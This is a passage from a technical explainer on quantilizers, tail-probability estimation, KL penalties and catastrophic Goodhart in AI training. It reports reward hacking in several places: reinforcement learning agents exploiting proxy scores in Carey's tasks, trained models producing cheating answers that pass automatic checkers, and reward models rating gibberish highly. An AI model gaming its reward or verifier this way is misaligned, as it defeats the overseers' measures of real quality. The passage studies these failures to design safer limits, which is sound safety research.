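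Under the ratio reading, a language model that always gives the same long answer will fail, even if most of the base model's answers have the same content, because any particular text of a few hundred words is extremely improbable under a base model. A researcher can relax the test by grouping equivalent answers and comparing the groups' probabilities. The guarantee then covers only costs that are the same for every answer in a group.

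### Carey's experiments

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In each, he gave the learning system a proxy score and judged it by a different, true score. To build a quantilizer, he ranked recordings of people doing the task by the proxy score and trained a neural network to copy those in the top fraction *q*. He compared the quantilizers with an imitator, which copied all the recordings, and with a reinforcement learning agent trained to maximize the proxy score.

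| Task | Proxy score | True score | Recordings | What the reinforcement learning agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper: make a one-legged robot travel | Average forward lean at the ankle | Staying up and moving forward | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
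| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

Carey gives the range of *q* as 0.125 to 0.5 when describing his methods, but lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01 with the results. The quantilizers had higher true scores than the reinforcement learning agents on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, the 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better in Hopper, where larger values of *q* made little difference, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. A smaller *q* raised the proxy score in Mountain Car and Hopper, as expected, but had no clear effect in Video Pinball.

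These results fit the theory poorly. The guarantee applies only in Video Pinball, the one task of the three where hidden effects can only be harmful, yet the quantilizers did best in Hopper. Carey says error came from having only samples from the reference and from networks that only approximated the top fraction of those samples. The samples were also few, since the top 1 per cent of the Hopper recordings and the top 10 per cent of the pinball recordings each contain 38 runs.

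In nearly all of its actions, the Hopper controller also applied forces that nobody in the reference had used, so the ratio reading fails and the guarantee doesn't cover those actions. The people who made the recordings could push each joint only fully forwards, fully backwards or not at all, while the trained controller applied the average of the pushes it predicted. The experiments did show that, on these tasks, copying the better demonstrations was safer than maximizing a flawed score.

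### Language models

A language model makes it easier to build a quantilizer, because a developer can draw as many samples as the budget allows and compute the probability of each. The developer estimates the score at which the top 1 per cent begins, then samples until an answer reaches it, which takes about 100 draws on average. Nobody appears to have published a test of a strict quantilizer built this way. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, last edited in 2024, describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives one likely reason, which is that the extra computation is large for the advantage it brings, so a quantilizer might not be competitive even if it were safer.

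Best-of-*n* is the closest method to quantilization in common use. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how true reward changes as such a method optimizes a proxy more strongly. The true reward may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Where it rises and then falls, the paper calls the turning point the hacking threshold. The cap of *n* on the density ratios limits the expected hidden harm beyond that threshold but does not indicate where the threshold is.

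Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, came closer by capping the density ratios directly. They start with a policy known to be safe and a second policy optimized for some reward. Wherever the optimized policy is more than β times as likely as the safe one to take an action, they cut that action's probability to β times the safe policy's, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. To choose β, they raise it step by step and use the safe policy's past results, reweighted by the density ratios, to estimate how often the new policy would break a safety rule. They stop before the estimate passes a limit the user has set. This guarantees that the expected rate of violations stays within the limit plus a small term for how much a single data point can change the choice of β.

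The capped policy follows the optimized policy wherever that policy stays under the cap, whereas a quantilizer fills up the best-scoring actions in order. The cap also requires violations to be measurable in the safe policy's past results, while Taylor's bound covers harms that nobody has thought to measure. But the user sets the limit on harm directly and never has to guess a value for *q*.

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on a language model with 14 million parameters, which is small by current standards. The model wrote artificial sequences of 32 symbols, designed to resemble the problem of improving a protein, and some were invalid because they broke the task's rules. The cap kept the share of invalid sequences under control, whereas the share soon rose above 80 per cent without it. When the user's limit on that share was above 60 per cent, the capped model found slightly better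 sequences than the uncapped one, probably because it wasted fewer attempts on invalid ones.

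## Estimating where an output ranks among reference samples

A language model can write more texts than anyone could list, so nobody can compute exactly how often a base model would match a given output. An experimenter has to estimate that tail probability from samples, in these steps:

1. Fix the prompt and everything else that affects the outputs, such as the length limit, the tools available and the temperature (a setting for how randomly the model picks its words).
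2. Draw one output from the policy and *N* outputs from the reference.
3. Score all of them in the same way.
4. Count the reference outputs that score at least as well as the policy's output. This count is *c*.
5. Estimate the tail probability as (*c* + 1)/(*N* + 1), and convert it to tail bits.
6. Repeat for many prompts, and report the whole distribution of results as well as the mean.

For the coding model whose program beat 990 of 1,000 samples, the estimate is (10 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or 6.5 bits, slightly below the 6.6 bits that the raw share gives. Adding one to both numbers treats the policy's output as one more draw from the reference. If it were, it would be equally likely to take any place among the *N* + 1, so an estimate of 0.01 or lower would occur at most 1% of the time. Without the added ones, an output that beat every sample would have an estimated tail probability of zero and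 infinitely many bits. On average, the estimate gives slightly too few bits.

The standard error depends mostly on *c* and is about 1.44/√*c* bits, which is 0.46 bits when *c* is 10 and 0.14 bits when *c* is 100. For the coding model, a 95 per cent interval runs from 5.8 to 7.7 bits.

The distribution over prompts shows more than the mean does. A policy that gets 3 bits on every prompt has about the same mean as one that behaves like the reference on 82 per cent of prompts and gets 10 bits on the rest, but a histogram of the tail probabilities separates them. The histogram should be flat when the reference is measured against itself, so the experimenter can check the procedure by putting one extra reference output per prompt through the same steps. If the resulting histogram isn't flat, something other than the policy is affecting the ranks. This control also gives the right baseline for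 the mean, which depends on the number of reference samples, *N*. The reference averages 1.44 bits against itself when *N* is large, but 1.40 with 100 samples and 1.16 with ten.

### Ties and noisy scores

Counting "at least as good" means that ties count against the policy, which matters a lot when the score is coarse. If 3 of 1,000 reference outputs score higher than the policy's output and 200 score the same, counting all the ties gives 2.3 bits, counting half of them gives 3.3, and ignoring them gives 8.0. Ignoring ties is wrong because it would assign too many bits to the reference's own outputs. Counting all of them is the cautious choice. Breaking ties at random restores the flat histogram but adds some noise.

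Measurement noise in the scores usually lowers the estimate. Suppose the reference's true scores follow a bell curve and the policy's output lies three standard deviations above the mean, which corresponds to 9.5 bits. If each measurement has a random error as large as the spread of the true scores, the output will typically measure about 5.9 bits, because the errors push many reference outputs with lower true scores above it. Averaging several measurements of every output brings the estimate back toward 9.5 bits.

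As long as the experimenter measures every output the same way, noise hides optimization but doesn't create the appearance of it. But if an engineer times the policy's program five times and keeps the fastest run, while timing each reference program only once, the policy will appear to optimize somewhat even if it is identical to the reference policy.

### What *N* samples can certify

An output that beats all *N* reference samples gets an estimate of log2(*N* + 1) bits, however good it is. The true value could also be lower, since the reference might do at least as well fairly often and have failed to do so this time by chance. If the tail probability is *p*, the chance that none of the *N* samples does at least as well as the output is (1 − *p*)^*N*. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*N*, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the tail probability is about 3/*N*.

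| Reference samples, none as good | Estimated tail bits | Bits certified with 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 11.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 18.3 |
| 3,150,000 | 21.6 | 20.0 |

Drawing ten times as many samples adds only 3.3 bits to what can be certified. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give an idea of how many samples are practical to draw. They drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from each of five language models, or 3.13 million answers per model. That many samples for a single prompt would be just about enough to certify 20 bits for one output.

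Testing many prompts helps to certify the policy's average number of bits across prompts. Suppose an experimenter tests 200 prompts with 1,000 reference samples each, and no reference output matches the policy's on any of them. The bound for each output is still 8.4 bits, but the 200,000 samples together put the average tail probability below about 3 in 200,000, so the policy averages at least 16 bits. However, a single output at the reference's median would raise the average tail probability to 0.0025 or more and lower the certified average to less than 9 bits.

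### Extrapolating the tail

One way past the limit is to fit a curve to the reference's best scores and extend it. The curve comes from extreme value theory, the part of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For most common distributions, the scores above a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, which has a scale and a shape parameter. The tail falls off exponentially if the shape is zero, falls off more slowly if it is positive, and stops at a maximum score if it is negative.

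Suppose an experimenter has 10,000 reference scores. The top 100 begin at 80 and exceed it by 5 points on average, and the policy's output scores 110, above all of them. The fitted tail probability depends on the shape:

| Shape | Tail probability of a score of 110 | Tail bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 in 9,800 | 13.3 |
| 0 | 1 in 40,000 | 15.3 |
| −0.2 | zero | infinite |

With only 100 scores, the standard error of the shape is about 0.1, so the data can hardly rule out any of the three. The fit is still useful slightly beyond the samples, but its uncertainty grows quickly, so estimates there are best reported as a range.

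The method also assumes that the same process produces both the ordinary good scores and the extreme ones. A base model might write programs whose speeds tail off smoothly, but once in a million attempts use a different, faster algorithm. Ten thousand samples will almost certainly not include that algorithm. If the policy has learned to use it every time, the fitted curve might assign 40 bits to its output, although the base model's one-in-a-million rate corresponds to only about 20 bits.

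The best evidence that such forecasts can work comes from extrapolating over queries, rather than over many outputs to one query. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces some undesired behavior, such as help with making dangerous chemicals. The largest elicitation probability in a set of queries grows predictably with the size of the set, and the paper's forecasts cover up to a thousand times as many queries as were tested. A factor of a thousand is about 10 bits, which would be a large gain here, but the scores of many outputs to one query may have a less regular tail.

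### Sampling where the good outputs are

Importance sampling estimates the tail probability without fitting a curve. The experimenter samples from a second model, the proposal, which produces high-scoring outputs more often than the reference does. Each output that scores at least as well as the policy's counts as *R*/*P*, where *R* is its probability under the reference and *P* its probability under the proposal. Every other output counts as zero, and the average over all samples estimates the tail probability. If half of the proposal's outputs score high enough and their average *R*/*P* is 1/500,000, the tail probability is one in a million, or about 20 bits. A few hundred samples could be enough for this estimate, whereas sampling directly from the reference would take millions.

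Angell and colleagues apply this to harmful answers. They make an unsafe version of each model by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's internal activations as it generates text. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations on unsafe and on safe examples. To keep the weights *R*/*P* from varying too much, they bring the unsafe version closer to the original by mixing the two models' word probabilities and by switching to the original after the first part of the answer. With 1,000 samples per request, they mostly matched their estimates from 10,000 plain samples, and overall they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could check the results only against 10,000 plain samples, so their experiments show that the method is accurate down to about one in ten thousand, or 13 bits, but not that it works at 20 or 30 bits.

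Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate even smaller probabilities in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They construct the proposal by changing the model's weights, using gradients to search for helpful changes. They test the method on more than 300 events, as rare as one in a billion (30 bits), for which they had independent estimates of the true probability.

Using the trained policy itself as the proposal is risky, even though it already produces high-scoring outputs. The proposal must be able to produce every output that the reference can produce, and in practice it must produce the important ones often enough to appear in the sample. Suppose 99 in 100 of the base model's fast programs use a hash table and the rest sort the data first, while the trained policy nearly always sorts. A sample from the policy will contain only sorting programs, so the estimated tail probability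 will be a hundred times too small and the measured optimization will be 6.6 bits too high. Mixing some of the reference's own probabilities into the proposal, as Angell and colleagues do, keeps every weight defined, but a small sample may still miss the hash-table programs. Importance sampling also requires the probability of each text under both models, so it can't be used when the reference is a population of people.

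Wu and Hilton's 2025 benchmark, which Parulekar and Liu (2026) re-examined in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, shows how large such errors can be. Each event is a particular token being a small model's most likely next token on a random input. The events have probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion inputs through each model. On the rarest events, Parulekar and Liu found that importance sampling over inputs often returned zero, an infinite overestimate in tail bits, because the search never found an input that triggered the event.

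Wu and Hilton's other approach splits the network's internal activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns *n* observed activations into *n*² artificial ones. It assumes that the two parts are independent, which isn't quite true. The method overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest events, so it would give too few bits. Parulekar and Liu also object that Wu and Hilton, before comparing the methods, adjusted each one's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real application.

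Parulekar and Liu propose multilevel splitting instead. A probability of one in a million is about the same as ten one-in-four chances in a row. The experimenter starts with a few hundred samples, keeps the best quarter, makes varied copies of these while rejecting any that fall below the new threshold, keeps the best quarter again, and so on. Multiplying the shares kept gives an estimate of the tail probability. The method assumes that the copies spread out over everything above each threshold rather than staying close to the few samples they came from. Parulekar and Liu make the copies by changing the network's activations, which requires a model of how those activations are usually distributed. Their estimates were less biased than those from the recombination method but varied more from one event to another. Which method performed better depended on whether they penalized underestimates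 more heavily than overestimates.

### Equivalent *n*

The equivalent *n* is a measure that needs far fewer samples. It is the *n* at which best-of-*n* sampling from the reference would do as well as the policy. Researchers usually estimate it from the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the policy's output beats a single reference output to the same prompt.

Best-of-*n* beats a random reference output *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time. Among *n* + 1 outputs drawn from the reference, each is equally likely to be the best, so any one of them beats the best of the other *n* only 1 time in *n* + 1. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* proves this for continuous scores. A win rate of *W* therefore corresponds to an equivalent *n* of *W*/(1 − *W*), so a policy that beats a random reference output 90 per cent of the time has an equivalent *n* of 9.

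*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that *n*/(*n* + 1) is only an upper limit on the win rate when outputs can tie or repeat, with ties counted as half a win. The win rate is close to this limit when every individual output is rare, as with long texts that have distinct scores. But on a test that the reference passes half the time, the win rate can't rise above 0.75, so the formula would never estimate *n* as more than 3, even for best-of-1,000.

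Each comparison needs only one reference output, and people can make comparisons without assigning numbers. However, the resulting estimates are imprecise for strong policies. A policy that wins 90 comparisons out of 100 has an equivalent *n* between about 5 and 19, with 95 per cent confidence. One that wins all 100 has an equivalent *n* of at least 33, and the data give no upper bound.

We can also define the equivalent *n* as the *n* at which best-of-*n* averages as many tail bits as the policy, which can give a very different value from matching win rates. Suppose a policy's outputs have a tail probability of one in a million on nine prompts out of ten, and it behaves like the reference on the tenth. It wins 95 per cent of comparisons with reference samples, so its equivalent *n* by win rate is 19. It also averages 18 tail bits, which gives an equivalent *n* of about 156,000. The values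 differ so much because the win rate depends on the average tail probability, which comes almost entirely from the prompts where the policy behaves like the reference, while the average number of tail bits comes mostly from the other prompts. The gap is much smaller for a 0.01-quantilizer, which optimizes equally strongly on every prompt. Its equivalent *n* is 199 by win rate and about 152 by tail bits.

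### When the curves cross

Equivalent *n* compares a single output from the policy with the best of *n* from the reference. Some researchers instead give both models the same number of attempts, *N*, plot each model's best-of-*N* score, and find the *N* where the curves cross. This crossing point measures something different. For example, a model trained to imitate best-of-9 sampling exactly has an equivalent *n* of 9, but its curve never crosses the reference's, because its best of *N* attempts is always as good as the reference's best of 9*N*.

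The curves can cross only if the trained model is less likely than the reference to exceed some high score. This happens when training makes a model reliable but narrow. For example, if a trained model always solves the same 60 of 100 mathematics problems, and the base model has a 1 per cent chance per attempt on each of 80, the trained model is far ahead on the first attempt. After about 138 attempts the base model has solved as many, and it eventually solves 20 more. In the data from Angell and colleagues, when both models had few attempts per request, a Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than a Qwen model, but it gave them to more requests when both had over 1,000 attempts.

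Extra attempts never hurt the trained model, so the crossing point is an upper bound on the equivalent *n* when both use the average score. This bound is sometimes very loose.

Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models caught up with models trained with verifiable rewards on mathematics at between 100 and 1,000 samples, according to *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). That paper tested whether the same holds for another task, writing code that draws a picture from a description. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model, and rewarded it for the similarity between the picture and the description according to SigLIP, a network that compares images with text. The trained model's lead shrank as *N* grew, and a straight line fitted to that lead reached zero at between a million and a hundred million samples,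 depending on how long the model had trained. Chen and colleagues conclude that reward training brought improvements that best-of-*N* could not match with any practical number of samples.

Part of the difference probably comes from the score. In mathematics an answer is right or wrong, so one success in *N* attempts gives the base model full marks, and a more reliable model can't score higher. The maximum similarity score is out of reach in practice, so the trained model can stay ahead by drawing slightly better pictures. The starting points also differed. Qwen-2.5-7B was very poor at drawing before training, scoring 8.8 out of 100 on a test of whether pictures had the right objects, colors and positions, compared with 60.8 afterward. A base model that can already solve many of the mathematics problems occasionally has a much smaller gap to close.

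Chen and colleagues' figure also rests on less direct evidence than the other. They extrapolated a straight line, which reaches zero at a million samples, and nobody generated that many pictures to check. If the lead levelled off, the curves would never cross, and if the base model occasionally drew something excellent, they would cross earlier. Their reference model had also already been through 30 steps of reward training. By then, it may have learned to produce valid drawing code, which the reward required, and it may have lost some of the original model's variety. These changes would move the crossing in opposite directions.

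Their curves also give the equivalent *n*, which is the *N* at which the reference's best-of-*N* score reaches the trained model's score with one sample. It can't be larger than the crossing point, and it may be small enough to find by sampling, without extrapolating.

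## KL divergence and why a small value gives no quantilizer guarantee

Tail bits require a score and many samples from the reference. KL divergence requires neither, which is part of its appeal. If a policy takes action *a* with probability *P(a)* and the reference takes it with probability *R(a)*, then

KL = Σ *P(a)* ln(*P(a)* / *R(a)*)

where the sum runs over all actions and the natural logarithm gives an answer in nats. Suppose the base model solves a programming problem with a hash table 90 per cent of the time and by sorting the other 10 per cent, while the coding model uses each method half the time. The coding model is 5 times as likely to sort and 0.56 times as likely to use a hash table, so its KL is 0.5 × ln 5 + 0.5 × ln 0.56, or 0.51 nats.

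The direction of KL divergence matters because the formula weights each logarithm by how often the policy takes the action. If the coding model always sorted, its KL from the base model would be ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Reversing the direction would give infinity, since the base model often uses hash tables and the coding model never would. The direction used here gives infinity when the policy does something the reference never does.

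To estimate KL, an experimenter samples outputs from the policy, computes each output's log-probability under the policy and the reference model, and averages the differences. For a language model, the KL of whole texts is the sum of the KLs at each token. An average of 0.1 nats per token comes to 50 nats over a 500-token answer, so a reported KL means little unless it is labeled as per token or per answer.

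In reward training, the penalty for moving away from the reference is usually β × KL, where β sets its strength. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) says the penalty is mainly meant to limit the damage from errors in the reward model, by keeping the policy close to the outputs on which developers trained that model. Beirami and colleagues add that a small KL suggests the policy has kept most of the reference's abilities. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 paper that proposes a different remedy for reward hacking, describes the KL penalty as the approach of most earlier work. Because developers already compute KL, they might also use it to measure optimization.

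However, a large KL can come from a peculiarity of the reference. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied controllers whose reference was a neural network trained to copy experts, in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*. The network became far too certain of its actions in situations away from those in the demonstrations. If the force applied by the policy and the reference has a standard deviation of 0.1 for both, a difference of 0.1 in their average force gives a KL of 0.5 nats. If both standard deviations are 0.01, the same difference gives 50 nats.

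### The KL of best-of-*n*

Best-of-*n* sampling shows how KL behaves when an experimenter sets the optimization strength. Let *u* be the share of reference outputs that score lower than a given output. For that output to win, one of the *n* draws must produce it and the other *n* − 1 must score lower, so its density ratio is *n* × *u*^(*n* − 1). The KL is therefore ln *n* plus (*n* − 1) times the average of ln *u* over the winning outputs. That average is −1/*n*, which gives

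KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The KL for best-of-*n* is 0.19 nats for *n* = 2, 1.84 for *n* = 16 and 5.91 for *n* = 1,000. The largest density ratio is *n*, and log *n* is never more than 1 nat above the KL, so here the KL is a good guide to the cap on the density ratios.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL formula, like the win-rate formula, is only an upper bound when outputs can repeat. If the reference has two equally likely outputs, the KL never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large *n* is. But for best-of-16 from a model that gives no answer a probability above one in a million, their bound shows that the formula overestimates the KL by less than 0.0005 nats.

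*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* shows that best-of-*n*'s win rate against the reference is within one percentage point of the highest any policy can reach at the same KL. A policy that beats the reference 94 per cent of the time, as best-of-16 does, must therefore have a KL of about 1.8 nats or more.

### What a KL value does bound

A policy whose outputs all fall in the reference's top fraction *q* has a KL of at least ln(1/*q*). The average of *R(a)*/*P(a)* over the policy's own choices is the total probability that the reference gives to the actions the policy takes, which is at most *q*. The average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average, so the average of ln(*R(a)*/*P(a)*) is at most ln *q*. The KL is the negative of this average, so it is at least ln(1/*q*). A *q*-quantilizer has exactly this KL, because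 its density ratio *P(a)*/*R(a)* is 1/*q* for every action it takes (ignoring the one at the cut-off). For example, a 0.01-quantilizer has a KL of 4.6 nats.

A similar bound applies to the average tail position, meaning tail bits measured in nats. If the reference's scores have no ties, its own tail positions follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1. Suppose the policy's positions average *m*. The bound comes from comparing them with an exponential distribution that also averages *m*:

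1. At position *s*, the density of the exponential distribution with average *m*, divided by that of the one with average 1, is e^(*s* − *s*/*m*)/*m*.
2. The logarithm of this ratio is *s* − *s*/*m* − ln *m*, which averages *m* − 1 − ln *m* over the policy's positions.
3. The KL between the policy's positions and the reference's is this average plus the KL between the policy's positions and the exponential distribution with average *m*. A KL is never negative, so the total is at least *m* − 1 − ln *m*.
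4. Grouping actions by position can only lower the KL, so the KL between the policies themselves is also at least *m* − 1 − ln *m*.

A policy with a KL of 0.1 nats can therefore average at most 2.2 tail bits, and a policy with a KL of 5 nats can average at most 11.7. The reference averages 1.44. These bounds hold for every score at once, including scores nobody has thought of. A small KL does show that the policy is mild on average.

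Policies with the same average position can differ in how strongly they favour extreme actions. Suppose a developer wants an average position of 2 nats. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.37 achieves this with a KL of 1 nat and makes no action more than 2.7 times as likely as under the reference. The policy with the lowest possible KL achieves it with 0.31 nats, but its density ratio at tail probability *t* is 1/(2√*t*), which has no upper limit. The ratio is already 500 at the threshold of the reference's top millionth. Minimizing KL thus favours the policy that puts more weight on the most extreme actions.

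### From closeness to mildness

These facts suggest an argument that trained models rarely do serious harm, but it relies on the false claim that a small KL means no action has become much more likely than under the reference. Its other premises are that training keeps the KL small, which developers can check, and that the reference rarely does serious harm, which is a separate question.

Suppose the reference takes some harmful action once in 10^30 attempts, and a policy takes it 1 per cent of the time but otherwise behaves like the reference. The density ratio for that action is 10^28, whose natural logarithm is 64.5. KL divergence weights this logarithm by the policy's 1 per cent probability of taking the action, so the action contributes 0.645 nats. The policy takes every other action slightly less often than the reference does, which subtracts 0.01. The total KL divergence is 0.63 nats.

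A quantilizer with the same KL divergence has *q* = 0.53, so it at most doubles the probability of any action and would take the harmful action with probability at most 2 × 10^-30. Treating a policy with a KL divergence of 0.63 nats as about as safe as that quantilizer would underestimate the probability of the harmful action by a factor of more than 10^27.

The error comes from treating KL, which is the policy's average log density ratio, as if it were the log of the largest ratio, which Taylor's guarantee depends on. The two are equal for a quantilizer because every action it can take has the same ratio, 1/*q*. In general, if no ratio exceeds 1/*q*, then KL is at most ln(1/*q*). A KL above ln(1/*q*) therefore shows that a policy breaks the cap, but a policy with a smaller KL can still break it.

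Defenders of the KL penalty can reply that training targets a specific policy, not an arbitrary one with a given KL. The policy that maximizes reward minus β × KL is exactly the reference distribution with each output's probability multiplied by e^(reward/β) and then rescaled. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no output's density ratio can exceed e^(1/β). With β = 0.1 the limit is about 22,000, so an action with a reference probability of 10^−30 would stay below 10^−25. With β = 0.01 the limit is about 10^43, which is too high to constrain that action's probability.

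The reply is stronger for a pass-or-fail reward. The ideal policy multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor. That factor can't exceed one over the reference's pass rate, so if the base model passes a set of tests 5 per cent of the time, no answer becomes more than 20 times as likely. The share of passing programs that cheat also stays exactly the same as under the reference.

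Real training approximates this ideal, because changing a network's weights to favour one answer also changes the probabilities of others. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, model training with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. In their model, weight changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones can favour cheating answers even more. When that happens, the share of cheating answers among accepted ones can grow. In their experiment with a language model, the reward rose while the share of correct answers fell.

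They also prove that a penalty computed only from the policy and the automatic checker can't guarantee fewer cheating answers without losing correct ones. The checker could accept the same answers in two worlds, where the correct ones in one world are the cheating ones in the other. Training would be identical in both, so an update that reduces cheating in one would reduce correct answers in the other. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but doesn't steer it away from cheating.

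### Catastrophic Goodhart

Whether a small KL divergence limits expected harm depends on how harm is distributed under the reference distribution. A quantity is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding a level falls more slowly than any exponential as the level rises, and light-tailed otherwise.

Suppose the harm is the time someone spends repairing the damage, and that under the reference this time is exponentially distributed with a mean of one hour. Tail positions have the same distribution, so the same bound applies, and a policy with a KL of 0.63 nats can cause at most 2.6 hours of repairs on average. The reference exceeds about 70 hours of repairs only once in 10^30 attempts, but causing that much damage 1 per cent of the time adds only 0.7 hours to the average.

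Now suppose the repair time exceeds *t* hours with probability 1/*t*² (for *t* of at least 1). This distribution is heavy-tailed and has an average of two hours. A policy could raise the chance of exceeding a million hours from one in 10^12 to one in 20,000. The average would rise to about 102 hours, with a KL divergence of less than 0.001 nats. Raising the chance of exceeding a billion hours to one in 20 million would have the same effect on the average, with a KL divergence of about 0.000001 nats.

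Kwa and colleagues prove this in general. If a quantity is heavy-tailed under the reference distribution, some policies make its average arbitrarily high while keeping their KL divergence from the reference arbitrarily close to zero. If it is light-tailed, a limit on KL also limits the average, which approaches the reference average as KL goes to zero. The paper extends the result to language models by changing the probability of each whole text according to its reward alone, then working out the next-token probabilities that produce this new distribution over texts.

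Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the utility light-tailed, some policies with almost no KL divergence from the base model get very high proxy rewards from rare texts with huge errors, while their average utility is no higher than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

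When error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, optimizing the penalized reward also raises utility. The penalized optimum multiplies each text's probability by e^(reward/β), which is e^(error/β) times e^(utility/β). Because of the independence, the distribution of utility shifts towards higher values regardless of the error. As β falls towards zero, average utility rises without limit if utility has no upper limit.

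Kwa and colleagues find the same split when an agent picks at random among the reference's outputs whose proxy reward is above a threshold. This agent is a quantilizer, although they present it as a possible model of a satisficer. If the error is independent of the utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average utility falls back to the reference's as the threshold rises. A very selective quantilizer would thus gain nothing from its selectiveness, and its limit on harm would be looser.

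Independence matters a great deal. In one of their examples, utility follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the error is zero except when utility lies between −1 and 1, where it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility. Yet the highest proxy rewards come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with lucky errors, so harder selection can't push the average utility past about 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1.)

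To see which case real reward models resemble, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The score distributions mostly looked like a bell curve, which is light-tailed, though the shape was ambiguous for the larger model's scores on random tokens.

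Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences with high rewards. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for Llama's own texts, but its log-probability under Llama was −1,340. A policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time and otherwise copied Llama would have a KL of 0.01 × (1,340 − 4.6), or 13.35 nats, and would gain only 0.026 in average reward. A quantilizer with the same KL would always pick from the top 1 in 630,000 of Llama's texts by reward, and would gain far more.

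That sequence has a probability of about one in 10^582, so raising it to 1 per cent adds much more KL than the 0.63 nats needed to raise a one-in-10^30 action to the same level. A KL penalty can outweigh the reward for this kind of gibberish without discouraging a harmful answer written in ordinary language. The search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2,000 possible sequences.

Light-tailed rewards suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, but the errors are probably not independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues think this dependence explains why Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that optimizing small reward models too far lowered true quality, even though such models appear light-tailed. They also note that the bad low-KL policies they describe are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that training may not find them.

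A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart in its original form, because no text can earn an enormous reward, but the harm that the reward leaves out may still be heavy-tailed. Bounding the reward can also create an error. Profits from trading shares are heavy-tailed, and an agent with a capped reward for profit would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Chi-squared and the maximum ratio

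Other divergences give more weight to large ratios. Chi-squared divergence is the average density ratio over the policy's own choices, minus 1. The maximum ratio is the largest density ratio of any action. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, describe the Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL at order 1, the logarithm of one plus chi-squared at order 2, and the logarithm of the maximum ratio at infinite order. A policy's Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises.

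For a *q*-quantilizer, the Rényi divergence from the reference distribution is ln(1/*q*) at every order. For the policy that takes the one-in-10^30 action 1 per cent of the time, it is 0.63 nats at order 1, 59.9 at order 2 and 64.5 at infinite order. A large gap between the orders therefore means that the policy has made a few actions vastly more likely.

For each divergence, the table uses the value for a 0.53-quantilizer as an upper limit and gives the highest probability that any policy within that limit could assign to a harmful event.

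| Chance of the event under the reference | KL up to 0.63 nats | Chi-squared up to 0.89 | Maximum ratio up to 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 26% | 10% | 1.9% |
| 1 in a million | 6.3% | about 1 in 1,000 | 1.9 in a million |
| 1 in 10^12 | 2.8% | about 1 in a million | 1.9 in 10^12 |
| 1 in 10^30 | 1% | about 1 in 10^15 | 1.9 in 10^30 |

Under the KL limit, making an event a million times rarer in the reference distribution barely lowers the maximum probability the policy can give it. Under the chi-squared limit, that maximum falls roughly with the square root of the event's reference probability. Only a limit on the maximum ratio of policy probability to reference probability gives the full quantilizer guarantee.

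Chi-squared can also support a guarantee about true reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of ρ under the reference. Measuring each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the reference, they prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × chi-squared)) / ρ

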